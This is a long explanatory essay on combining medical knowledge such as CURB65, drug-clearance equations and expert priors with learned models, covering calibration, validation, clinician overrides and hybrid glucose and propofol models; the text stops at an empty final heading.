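# Does combining domain knowledge with learned models help in high-stakes medicine? Hybrid approaches and their limits

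## What is combined, and what counts as better

Doctors have long used medical knowledge, such as how a disease progresses or how quickly the kidneys clear a drug, to predict what will happen to a patient. Computers can make the same kind of prediction by finding patterns in the records of earlier patients. A hybrid system's output depends on both domain knowledge, meaning what medicine already holds to be true about a problem, and a learned model, meaning a model whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Domain knowledge may be an equation, a rule, a causal diagram, a textbook passage or a clinician's judgment, and it can be wrong. Learned models range from short regression formulas to large neural networks.

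People want to combine medical data with medical knowledge because the two have different weaknesses. Medical records are often scarce and full of errors, and a model trained only on them may learn patterns that do not hold elsewhere. Medical knowledge is seldom enough to work out how a dozen risk factors add up in one person. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024) argue in *Medical-informed machine learning* that combining the two should become standard practice in medicine. They also concede that thousands of studies have applied machine learning to medical data and only a handful have contributed much to care.

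### Three estimates for one patient

Suppose a 78-year-old woman arrives at hospital with pneumonia. She is alert, breathes 24 times a minute and has a blood pressure of 130/75, but her blood urea is 9 mmol/litre, which is high. Her doctors want to know how likely she is to die.

A textbook rule gives an answer within a minute. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells hospital doctors to use the CURB65 score. It gives one point each for confusion, urea above 7 mmol/litre, a breathing rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The woman scores two, for her urea and her age, which puts her risk of death between 3% and 15%. At that score the guideline leaves several options open, from hospital-supervised care at home to a bed on a ward. (The rule is not pure textbook. Its developers fitted a regression to about a thousand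 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, then left out albumin, a blood test that did predict death, because many hospitals could not get it routinely. It counts as domain knowledge because doctors now apply it as settled, without refitting it.)

A model can instead be fitted to patient records, so that the fitting sets the cut-offs rather than a doctor. Odeyemi, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Early machine learning prediction of hospitalized patients at low risk*, trained a gradient boosting machine on the records of 4,379 pneumonia patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. This method builds a long series of small decision trees, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. For the woman of 78, the model would take her age, sex, race, other illnesses, vital signs and blood results from the first six hours, and return a single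 probability that she would die in hospital or need advanced breathing support, such as a ventilator. This probability is not directly comparable with the CURB65 band because it covers a wider event.

The consultant on the ward round has the same numbers as the model and can also see the patient. She may notice that the patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, or hear from a daughter that the patient stopped eating three days ago. Such facts are private information if the model's data don't include them, and they may allow the consultant to add something even to a model that is more accurate than she is.

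### Where the knowledge enters

Domain knowledge can be combined with a learned model before training, inside the model, after training, or at the bedside. Computer scientists usually count only the first three. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by von Rueden and colleagues, requires that the knowledge exist before learning starts, come from somewhere other than the data, and enter training explicitly. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) is stricter and treats the everyday use of expertise to prepare variables as conventional practice. A broader definition is more useful for judging whether knowledge helps, because a doctor's choice of variables can change a prediction as much as an equation can.

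Before training, people decide what data the model will receive and what it will predict. *The use of machine learning based models to predict the severity* (Lythgoe, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eleven pneumonia studies. In some of them, the model predicted a "dire outcome", which experts had defined as death within 30 days, intensive care for respiratory failure, arrest or shock, or one of a list of severe complications. The reviewers marked down three of the eleven studies because their outcomes were too broad and overlapped with the predictors.

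Inside the model, knowledge can take the form of a mechanistic model, that is, equations that describe how a bodily process works. The equations of fluid flow, for example, can help to predict how far blood pressure drops along a vessel. Knowledge can also change what the training rewards. Sirocchi and colleagues did this with records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. They took two rules from public health guidelines: a body mass index of at least 30 with a glucose reading of at least 126 means diabetes, and an index of at most 25 with a reading of at most 100 means health. A neural network learns by reducing a penalty for each patient, here

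L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the woman developed diabetes and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability. Wherever a guideline rule had given the right answer, Sirocchi and colleagues multiplied the penalty by four, so that the network paid most for errors that the guideline would have avoided. The altered network caught 72% of the women who developed diabetes, against 60% for the ordinary one. But fewer of its positive predictions were right (63% against 69%), and overall accuracy hardly moved. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

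Clinicians or rules can correct a model after training. In another test on the same records, the researchers threw out any prediction that contradicted the guideline rules. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.9%, but the filter removed about one in eighteen predictions, leaving those women without an answer. Clinicians can also edit a model whose workings they can read, for instance to remove a false association. *Perspective* (Bohr, Altstidl and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly learned that asthma protects against pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment.

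At the bedside, a clinician weighs the model's output without changing the model. NICE, for example, tells doctors to use CURB65 together with clinical judgment, bearing in mind that other illnesses or pregnancy can affect the score. NICE gives no formula for weighing the score against that judgment.

Most research on building domain knowledge into learned models focuses on the model itself. In *Medical informed machine learning*, Leiser, Rank and colleagues found 181 uses of domain knowledge in 177 medical studies, and 123 of those uses changed the model's structure or training procedure. As next steps, 59 of the studies listed further experiments and only 10 listed validation with practitioners.

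### Better than what, and by which measure

Whether a combination helps depends on what it is compared with. Augmentation means that a clinician with a model does better than the clinician alone. Complementarity, a harder test, means that the combination does better than either one alone. Suppose that a clinician judges 70 of 100 patients correctly, a model judges 85 correctly, and the clinician with the model's advice judges 80 correctly. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the model alone would have judged five more patients correctly.

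The same distinction applies when the parts are a rule and a learned model. It makes the choice of comparison important, because a new system can look good against a weak model. Kwok, Loke and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, had already found 20 published models for this one problem that could serve as the comparison.

What researchers measure matters just as much. Many studies run a system on stored data and check its predictions against the records. Others use a process measure, which captures what clinicians did or wrote. For example, NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), a quality standard for hospitals and general practices, calls for adults with pneumonia to have a CRB65 or CURB65 risk assessment (CRB65 omits the blood test). A hospital could reach 100% on that measure without any more patients surviving. A patient outcome is what happened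 to the patient, such as recovery, treatment failure or death. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as blood glucose, that stands in for a patient outcome. Its usefulness depends on how strongly it is linked to what patients care about.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Studies on stored data most often report the AUROC, also called the c-statistic or AUC. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the outcome.

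The ten invented patients below show how far the two can come apart. Model B's figures are simply one fifth of model A's.

| Patient | Risk of death, model A | Risk of death, model B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 14% | Died |
| 2 | 65% | 13% | Died |
| 3 | 60% | 12% | Survived |
| 4 | 55% | 11% | Died |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | Survived |
| 6 | 30% | 6% | Survived |
| 7 | 25% | 5% | Died |
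| 8 | 20% | 4% | Survived |
| 9 | 15% | 3% | Survived |
| 10 | 10% | 2% | Survived |

Four patients died and six survived, which makes 24 pairs of one who died and one who survived. In 20 of those pairs, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Both models have the same AUROC because they rank the patients in the same order, but their calibration differs. Model A predicts an average risk of 60% for the first five patients, three of whom died, and 20% for the last five, one of whom died. Model B predicts 12% and 4% for the same two groups. (Ten patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice.) If a hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk above 15% as high-risk, which is where NICE's top band begins, model B would flag no patients.

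Real tools fail this way too, whether they come from textbooks or data. Schuetz, Wolbers and colleagues (2010), in *Prohormones for prediction of adverse medical outcome in community-acquired pneumonia*, tested CURB65 and a longer score, the Pneumonia Severity Index, on 925 patients in six Swiss hospitals. The index ranked patients well by risk of death (AUROC 0.84), but it overestimated deaths in its highest-risk class, implying a rate of 29.6% when the actual rate was 17.2%.

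Clinicians, like models, can rank patients by risk reasonably well and still misjudge the risk itself. *A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* (Faisal, Khatoon and colleagues, 2019) asked consultants in York to estimate the risk of death for 409 elderly patients and compared their estimates with those of a learned model that used age, sex, vital signs and blood tests. Among patients with complete blood tests, the AUROC was 0.72 for the consultants and 0.75 for the model, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though the consultants also had the patient's history and examination. Both greatly underestimated the risk. Across all 409 patients, the average estimate was about 16% for the consultants and 10% for the model, but 32% died. The model was developed on a population with 5% mortality, which may account for part of its error. In *Acute internal medicine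 physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, physicians ranked patients about equally well (0.73) but overestimated the risk on average.

Calibration nonetheless gets little attention. Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, tabulated 18 studies of models that diagnose pneumonia, and only one reported calibration.

### New patients and randomized trials

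A model nearly always performs best on the patients who supplied its training data. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it, and the drop in performance can be large. A South Korean model for intensive care had an AUROC of 0.964 on later patients from its own hospital and between 0.870 and 0.890 in three outside databases, according to *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*.

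The Mayo Clinic pneumonia model lost much less by that measure. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) tested it unchanged on 4,622 patients from a Boston hospital, and its AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.689. Its calibration was poor, though. When it predicted a 40% risk, the true risk was closer to 70%, and it overestimated the risk for low-risk patients. Adjusting the output to the Boston data largely corrected this, but a hospital needs its own outcome records to do that. The paper's abstract reports the AUROC but not the calibration.

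External validation shows only that a model predicts well. To find out whether using it changes anything for patients, researchers need a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not have it. But hospitals that adopt a new tool may differ from others in staffing, money or the patients they admit. Such differences can cause confounding, in which a third factor creates a link between use of the tool and survival by influencing both. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the tool to patients, clinicians or wards at random. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

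Each kind of study can therefore answer only some of the questions. Tests on stored data can show whether a hybrid predicts better than a rule or a data-only model. If clinicians recorded their own estimates before the outcome was known, these tests can also show whether the hybrid predicts better than they do, a kind of comparison that the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous in the 1950s. Such tests cannot show what a clinician would have done with the hybrid's advice. Experiments that give clinicians the same kind of case with and without a model's advice can measure augmentation, and also complementarity if the researchers score the model alone, but they usually record clinicians' judgments rather than patients' outcomes. Observing a system in routine use can reveal how staff respond to it and how patients fare, but confounding makes it hard to tell whether the system caused those results.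 Only a randomized trial that follows patients to their outcomes can show with much confidence that they do better because of the system. Such a trial will normally test only augmentation, because testing complementarity would also require a group of patients managed by the model without a doctor, which few hospitals would allow.

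## When theory says a combination should beat its parts

Simple algebra shows when combining domain knowledge with data should beat using either alone, before anyone tests the combination on patients. The answer depends on how the two are combined. A statistician can mix an expert's guess with data, a formula can average two predictions, or a clinician can overrule a model case by case.

### An expert's guess and some patients

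Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg on average, though nobody knows this yet. An expert who has worked with similar drugs guesses 15, so her guess is off by b = 3. She expresses her uncertainty as a standard deviation, t. If t is 1, she is claiming a 95% chance that the true average is within about 2 mmHg of her guess. Researchers then give the drug to n patients, whose responses vary around the true average with a standard deviation, s, of 10.

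The average response of these patients will differ from the truth by chance. Its mean squared error, which is the squared distance from the truth averaged over many repetitions of the study, is s²/n. A Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the data. The data receive the weight

a = t² / (t² + s²/n),

so they count for more when there are more patients or when the expert admits to more doubt. The error of this estimate comes partly from chance and partly from the mistaken guess:

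a² × s²/n + (1 − a)² × b².

The combination beats the data alone when this sum is less than s²/n. Moving the chance terms to one side and dividing by (1 − a) gives (1 − a)b² < (1 + a)s²/n. Putting in the formula for a then leaves

b² < 2t² + s²/n.

With b = 3, t = 1 and s = 10, the condition is 9 < 2 + 100/n, which holds only for 14 or fewer patients. The table gives the mean squared error for this expert and for one who makes the same guess but states a standard deviation of 3.

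| Patients | Data alone | Data and guess, t = 1 | Data and guess, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.00 | 8.36 | 6.62 |
| 14 | 7.14 | 7.03 | 3.98 |
| 15 | 6.67 | 6.92 | 3.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.099 |

The guess alone has a squared error of 9 regardless of the number of patients. With up to 14 patients, even the overconfident expert's combination has a lower error than either the guess or the data alone, which is called complementarity. With 100 patients, its squared error is two and a half times that of the data alone. The combination using the expert with t = 3 is never worse than the data alone, because 2t² is 18, which is more than 9. Both experts made the same mistake about the drug, so the harm comes from overconfidence.

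More generally, a guess is safe with any number of patients if it misses by no more than about 1.4 of the expert's own standard deviations. An expert who judges her uncertainty correctly will still miss by more than that on roughly one question in six, if her errors follow a bell curve. But over many questions her squared misses will average t², which is half the largest safe value, so she can expect to gain overall.

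Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review another form of the same result, which they credit to a 1994 paper by Samaniego and Reneau. They conclude that the Bayesian estimate is better than the frequentist one unless the expert is both "misguided" and "stubborn". In one of their examples, a guess three standard errors from the truth still improves the estimate if the data get more than 80% of the weight. With 100 patients, the blood pressure guess is also exactly three standard errors from the truth. The overconfident expert gave the data 50% of the weight, and the more modest one gave them 90%.

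### Confidence as a number of patients

Few doctors think about their knowledge in standard deviations, so it may be easier to ask how many patients someone who knew nothing at first would have to see to become as confident as the expert. Statisticians call this number the equivalent sample size. In the blood pressure example it is s²/t², so the expert with t = 1 was claiming knowledge worth 100 patients, and the one with t = 3 was claiming about 11. A guess that is off by 3 is about as accurate as the average of 11 patients, so the second expert had valued her knowledge correctly and the first had overvalued it ninefold.

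*Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 1995) applies the same idea to a whole set of medical relationships. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows usually run from causes to their direct effects. Each variable also has a table of probabilities, with one set for every combination of its direct causes' values. In the paper's example, about patients on ventilators in intensive care, an expert draws the arrows, fills in the probabilities and gives one equivalent sample size for the whole network. A program then adds, removes or reverses arrows to search for a network that fits both the expert's beliefs and the patient records.

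For any single probability, the calculation is just counting. Suppose the expert believes that 30% of patients with a certain combination of causes will develop a complication, and her confidence in that figure is worth 50 patients. This is like having already seen 15 complications in 50 patients. If the records show 20 complications in 200 patients, the new estimate is

(15 + 20) / (50 + 200) = 14%.

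Had she claimed that her belief was worth 1,000 patients, the estimate would be 320/1,200, or 27%, and the records would hardly have mattered.

The researchers tested how much confidence to place in an expert's network. They treated a published ventilator network as the truth and used it to generate 10,000 artificial patients. They then created mistaken "experts" by adding, deleting and reversing arrows in the network and disturbing its probabilities. The program learned best with an equivalent sample size of 64 when the network was moderately damaged, and 16 when the researchers doubled the damage setting. With an undamaged network, more confidence was always better.

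They were surprised to find that once the damage exceeded roughly the higher of those two levels, the program did better with no expert opinion in its starting probabilities, for databases of 100 to 10,000 patients. Even then, the expert's diagram was very useful as a starting point for the search.

This seems to contradict the algebra, which implies that even a terrible guess helps a little if its weight is small enough. But the gain from such a small weight may be too small to notice. A network also contains many guesses, and a single equivalent sample size expresses the same confidence in all of them. Heckerman and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too simple, since an expert may know one part of a problem much better than another. The tests also involved no real experts, whose mistakes are probably less random than the damage was.

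### Averaging two predictions

A clinician and a model can also each make a prediction for the same patient, and a formula can average the two. Suppose that both try to predict how far a patient's blood pressure will fall. The model's typical error, s₁, is 4 mmHg and the clinician's, s₂, is 6, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the clinician's prediction gets a weight of w, the average has a mean squared error of

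(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂.

At w = 0 this is simply the model's own error, s₁². As w starts to rise from zero, the error changes at a rate of 2(r s₁s₂ − s₁²). That rate is negative, meaning that the clinician's prediction helps, only if

r < s₁/s₂.

Here the limit is 4/6, or 0.67. The table shows the typical error of the average (the square root of its mean squared error) at different correlations.

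| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the clinician | Error with that weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 3.33 | 3.61 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 3.73 | 4.07 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 4.00 | 4.75 |

(Above 0.67 the formula actually gives the clinician a negative weight, which would mean moving the prediction away from whatever she thinks. The table leaves this out.)

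Even at a correlation of 0.5, adding the clinician's prediction lowers the error by less than 2%. A plain average is riskier because it beats the model only if the correlation is below 0.25. Choosing better weights requires a record of each predictor's past errors. Bates and Granger (1969) used such errors to combine two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

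The benefit of combining therefore depends heavily on how correlated the errors are. Armstrong's review *Combining Forecasts* describes the ideal as a pair of forecasts whose errors cancel out, but reports that in practice errors are almost always positively correlated, often highly. The same is likely in medicine, because a clinician and a model usually work from the same blood tests and vital signs. Their estimates can also both be too high or too low on average, a possibility the algebra above assumes away. For example, the York consultants and the learned model both greatly underestimated elderly patients' risk of death, so averaging their estimates would still give an underestimate.

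The condition also means that the second most accurate predictor is not always the best one to add. Suppose a hospital has the model with an error of 4 and is considering a second model, trained on the same records, with an error of 4.5. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second model adds nothing, because the correlation is above the limit of 4/4.5, or 0.89. A clinician with an error of 6 would be more useful if private information kept the correlation with the first model's errors down to 0.3.

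### Overruling a model

On a ward, the clinician usually reads the model's answer and either accepts it or replaces it with her own, rather than calculating a weighted average of the two. There is less evidence that this works than there is for combining independent human and AI judgments with a formula, where gains are well documented (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*). An earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies, many of them not medical, found that when people had to use an AI system's output themselves, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

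The arithmetic of overruling is simple. Cases in which the clinician accepts the model's answer don't change the score, so

change in correct answers = number of overrides × (clinician's accuracy − model's accuracy),

with both accuracies measured only on the cases that she overrides.

Suppose a model recommends one of several antibiotics in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. A clinician overrides 100 of its recommendations. Of those 100 cases, the model is right in 60, the clinician is right in 30, and both are wrong in 10. The overrides reduce the number of correct choices from 900 to 870, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

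This clinician is quite good at noticing when the model is unreliable. The model was wrong in 40% of the cases she overrode but in only 7% of those she left alone. Her overrides still made things worse, because she could recognize doubtful answers but didn't reliably have better ones. When there are only two possible answers, such as admitting a patient or sending them home, an override is correct only when the model is wrong. Overriding therefore helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician overrides.

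The clinician's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula. A doctor who would get only 800 of the 1,000 cases right by herself could still improve on the model if she intervened rarely and for good reasons. If she overrode 20 cases in which the model was right 4 times and she was right 15 times, the total would rise to 911. (All of this counts every mistake as equally bad. A hospital might accept more wrong answers overall if the overrides prevented the most dangerous ones.)

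To override a model well, clinicians need to know where they do better than it does, which is hard to learn without finding out who was right. Only 10 of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Combinations seemed to do better in those conditions, but the evidence was tentative, and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally.

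Another option is to decide in advance where clinicians' judgment should count. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sort patients into groups within which no practical model can tell who is at higher risk. They let the physician's judgment change the prediction only in groups where past cases show that it improves it. To know this, a hospital would need enough past cases with recorded physician judgments in each group.

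### Whether large databases make built-in knowledge unnecessary

The blood pressure table also supports an argument against hybrids. The modest expert's guess cut the error by almost three quarters with 4 patients, but by only about 1% with 1,000. If the number of patients keeps growing, writing down what experts know may not be worth the time.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes a stronger version of this argument about AI research in general. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their systems, he writes, and general methods that used far more computation eventually overtook those systems. In his view, built-in knowledge always helps at first but later stops producing gains and even gets in the way, partly because it makes systems more complicated and less suited to general methods.

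Some evidence that larger models perform better now comes from medicine itself. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, has trained models to continue a patient's record one event at a time, much as an LLM continues a text. To estimate the risk of an event, a model generates dozens of possible futures for the patient and counts how many include it. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on the records of 118 million patients and tested them on 78 tasks. Performance improved with size, and the largest model generally matched or beat learned models built for each task. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, for example, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting the complications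 of high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, drew on data from 191 million patients and raised the AUROC for predicting a return to hospital to 0.799. Errors in predicting blood test results after a change of treatment fell by 18% to 46%. Predictions of new diseases, such as dementia and heart failure, hardly changed.

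These results show that a general model can replace many specialised ones, but not that domain knowledge has stopped helping. The specialised models were also learned from data, and none of the comparisons was with a hybrid built around medical equations or rules. The newer model also relies on more than scale. Its developers set the ranges for blood pressure and weight partly on clinical advice, and they included children's weight because body mass index is a poor measure in the very young. They also recorded blood test results on a finer scale at the extremes so that the model could distinguish a mildly raised result from a critical one. Nagarathnam and colleagues think that changes to how test results are given to the model may explain some of the improvement in predicting them, but their comparison can't separate the effect of these changes from that of a larger model.

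Medicine also differs from Sutton's examples in where the data come from. A Go program can produce as many games as needed by playing against itself, so more computation means more data, but computation can't produce more patients with a rare disease. The algebra depends on the number of patients whose data are relevant to the question, which may be tiny even in an enormous database.

Childhood polyarteritis nodosa, a severe inflammation of the blood vessels, is an extreme case. It affects about one child in a million, according to *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, a paper on the design of the MYPAN trial. Epic's newer model drew on the records of 49 million children, so at that rate about 50 would have the disease. Almost all children with it die without treatment, but the standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. The trial's designers searched the literature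 and found no randomized trial of any treatment for the disease in children.

The MYPAN trial was to compare cyclophosphamide with mycophenolate mofetil in 40 patients. If about 70% of patients recovered on each drug, a trial of that size could estimate the difference only to within about 28 percentage points either way. The designers therefore brought together fifteen experts, who also considered data from a trial of the two drugs in a related disease. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* reports their consensus that the most likely rates of remission within six months were 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate. The designers planned to update these figures with the trial's results. With so few patients, the experts' views, and any overconfidence in them, could greatly affect the conclusion. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* notes that researchers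 have to rely on expert opinion when no relevant earlier data exist, and points to a large literature on the biases that can distort it.

New treatments have the same problem at first, because no database yet contains patients who have had them. Epic's newer model includes a procedure only if it appears at least 10,000 times in the records, and a numerical blood test only if there are at least 400,000 results. These limits keep about 99% of all test results but exclude a new operation that surgeons have performed 5,000 times. Even for common treatments, estimating what a change in prescription caused, rather than predicting what happened after it, requires causal assumptions as well as data.

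Other gaps don't close as the number of patients grows. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own wards but may never hear about a death at home, and adding more hospitals with the same gap doesn't fix it. In the blood pressure example, suppose the records leave out certain patients, which shifts the average by 2 mmHg. The mean squared error would then be 4 + s²/n, which stays above 4 even with a hundred million patients.

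The same applies to what a clinician sees but nobody writes down. Alur and colleagues studied patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut. Among patients with the same score on a standard risk formula, physicians' decisions about whom to admit still helped predict who would come to harm. The formula uses only nine facts about each patient, so a model with access to the full record might pick up some of what the physicians noticed, but not anything that was never recorded. That limitation may shrink as hospitals record more.

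## Tests on stored data: physiological equations with learned corrections

Some researchers start from a mechanistic model, the equations for a bodily process, and train a neural network to correct it. Most tests so far have used stored or simulated data.

### A drug leaving the blood

The simplest mechanistic model of a drug assumes that the body removes it in proportion to how much is there:

dC/dt = −kC.

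C is the drug's concentration in the blood, dC/dt is how fast that concentration changes, and k sets the speed of removal. k equals the volume of fluid that the kidneys and liver clear of the drug each hour, divided by the volume through which the drug spreads.

Suppose a patient receives 100 mg of a drug that spreads through 20 litres, and her kidneys clear 4 litres an hour. The concentration starts at 5 mg/litre and k is 4/20, or 0.2 per hour. Solving the equation gives C = 5e^(−0.2t) after t hours, so the concentration halves every

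ln 2 / k = 0.693 / 0.2 = 3.5 hours.

If a patient's drug concentration starts at about 5 mg/litre and the half-life is 3.5 hours, it will be about 2.5 mg/litre after 3.5 hours and 1.25 after 7. If kidney disease halves her clearance, the half-life doubles to 7 hours and the same dose gives her twice the total exposure to the drug.

Two numbers, the volume and k, determine the curve, so a few blood samples are enough to estimate it. A neural network with no equation would have to learn the curve's shape from many patients. But the equation is too simple for many drugs. Some of the drug may collect in fat and return to the blood later, or the liver may reach its capacity at high doses and remove a smaller share.

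### Adding a learned correction

If a pump delivers the drug at a rate u into a volume V, the equation gains a term, u/V. A hybrid keeps both known terms and adds a learned correction to each:

dC/dt = [−kC + f(C, x)] + [1/V + g(C, x)] × u.

Here x stands for facts about the patient, such as age and weight, and f and g are neural networks. f corrects the prediction of what would happen without treatment, and g corrects the predicted effect of the treatment. At 5 mg/litre, for example, the equation above implies a fall of 1 mg/litre per hour. If the concentration falls by only 0.8 mg/litre per hour in elderly patients, f should learn to add 0.2 for them.

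To train the networks, a program starts from a known concentration, adds up the changes over many small time steps and compares the resulting curve with the measurements. It then adjusts f and g to reduce the difference.

Because the two corrections are separate, the second bracket drops out between doses, when u is zero, and data from those periods train only f. At any given concentration, doubling the infusion rate doubles its immediate predicted effect, even at rates that no patient in the data received. This makes predictions about new doses more reliable if the drug behaves this way, and less reliable if it doesn't.

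### Choosing a dose of propofol

In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid of this kind for propofol, the most widely used intravenous anaesthetic. They started with equations that Schnider and colleagues published in 1998 and had fitted to just 24 healthy adults. The equations divide the body into three parts (blood and well-supplied organs, muscle, and fat) and include a delay before the drug acts on the brain. Infusion pumps in operating theatres already use these equations to calculate doses, though only trials can show whether model-based dosing helps patients.

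Meir and colleagues took the age, sex, weight, height and opioid use of 12,155 real patients from a public database of hospital records and simulated everything else. To simulate how each patient's body handled propofol, they used a newer set of equations, which Eleveld and colleagues had fitted to data from about 1,000 people. The task was to choose the dose that would bring the propofol concentration in the brain closest to a target. Meir and colleagues compared Schnider's equations alone, a neural network alone, and Schnider's equations with learned corrections for the blood and the brain.

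They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less, then tested all three models on similar patients and on older or heavier ones. The error was the percentage difference between the chosen dose and the best one. In the paper's example, the best dose for a 68-year-old woman weighing 65 kg is 1.3 mg/kg. The available doses rose in steps of 0.1 mg/kg, so choosing 1.4 mg/kg instead would be an error of about 8%. The table ranks the models by their average error over 20 repetitions.

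| Test patients | Lowest error | Middle | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training patients | Network alone | Hybrid | Equations alone |
| Over 60 or body mass index over 30 | Hybrid | Network alone | Equations alone |
| Over 60 and body mass index over 30 | Hybrid | Equations alone | Network alone |

The paper concludes that the hybrid outperformed both alternatives, but it did so only for patients unlike those in the training data. The plain network did better for the others.

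Part of that advantage may come from the design of the comparison. Schnider's equations were based on data from 24 adults aged 26 to 81, so the hybrid had indirect information about people over 60 that the plain network lacked. The plain network also tracked drug concentrations only in the blood and the brain, so it could not represent drug stored in muscle and fat, as the hybrid could. A network with some memory of earlier doses would have been a stronger competitor.

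The simulation also favored the hybrid, because Eleveld's equations have the same three compartments as Schnider's. The corrections mainly had to compensate for wrong parameter values in a structure that was already right. Real patients may differ in ways that neither set of equations describes, and the study includes no measured propofol concentrations to show whether they do.

Meir and colleagues write that a network alone may do better than a hybrid if the equations are so poor that they need huge corrections. They also say that learned corrections may only add noise when the equations are already good. This fits the algebra of the expert's guess, in which knowledge helped if it was close enough to the truth, given the amount of data available.

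### How a network can cancel the equations

A flexible correction can also undo the knowledge that it was meant to improve. Suppose that f learns to equal kC + h, where h is some other function of the concentration. The first bracket of the hybrid is then

−kC + kC + h = h,

and the equation has disappeared. Because h can take almost any shape, the hybrid can now fit the training data as well as a plain network, but it has lost the protection that the equation offered on unfamiliar patients. Its accuracy on familiar ones may give no hint of the problem.

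Meir and colleagues describe this as a well-known difficulty. To reduce it, they fixed the equations first, trained only the corrections and started them close to zero. This makes the network less likely to replace the equations, but a large enough correction could still outweigh them.

The loss matters most when a doctor wants to compare treatments. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, show why with an artificial example modelled on type 1 diabetes, in which people must inject insulin because their bodies no longer make it. Call the carbohydrate a person eats x₁ and the insulin she takes x₂. In the example, glucose y follows

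dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂,

so carbohydrate raises it and insulin lowers it. But people take insulin when they eat, and here x₂ is always very close to 1.5x₁. The combined effect in the data is therefore x₁ − 1.5x₁, or −0.5x₁.

A model could instead learn −2x₁ + x₂. In the same data, this equals −2x₁ + 1.5x₁, which is also −0.5x₁. Its predictions are just as accurate, yet it implies that food lowers glucose and insulin raises it. A patient with dangerously low glucose who followed it would take insulin instead of eating. More data of the same kind would not help much, because the two models' predictions differ only when someone eats without taking the usual insulin.

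### Glucose after exercise

Zou and colleagues then tested the models on real data from people with type 1 diabetes. Exercise can make their glucose fall dangerously low, and fear of this keeps many of them from exercising. From a study of 497 adults, the researchers selected 143 exercise sessions by 78 people who were under 40, had a body mass index below 30 and used insulin pumps that did not adjust insulin delivery automatically. Each model received about four hours of glucose readings, insulin doses, meals, heart rate and step counts, and predicted glucose for the 30 minutes after exercise. It also received the insulin, food and activity recorded during those 30 minutes.

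The equations came from the UVA/Padova simulator, which American regulators accept in place of pre-clinical trials for automated insulin delivery, a technology that has also been tested in patients. Zou and colleagues built three hybrids from a simplified version of these equations. The least flexible kept the equations but let their parameters change over time. The second also added learned corrections. The most flexible kept only the diagram of which quantities could affect which others, and used neural networks to learn the rest.

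The hybrids generally predicted glucose more accurately than either the full simulator or the purely learned models. The researchers also tested whether each model could identify which of three options, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 g of carbohydrate, would produce the highest average glucose. Most of the hybrids and learned models did no better than guessing, which would be wrong 67% of the time, and the hybrids tended to get worse as they became more flexible. In one case the most flexible hybrid predicted higher average glucose from eating no carbohydrate than from eating 100 g.

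### A penalty for ranking treatments wrongly

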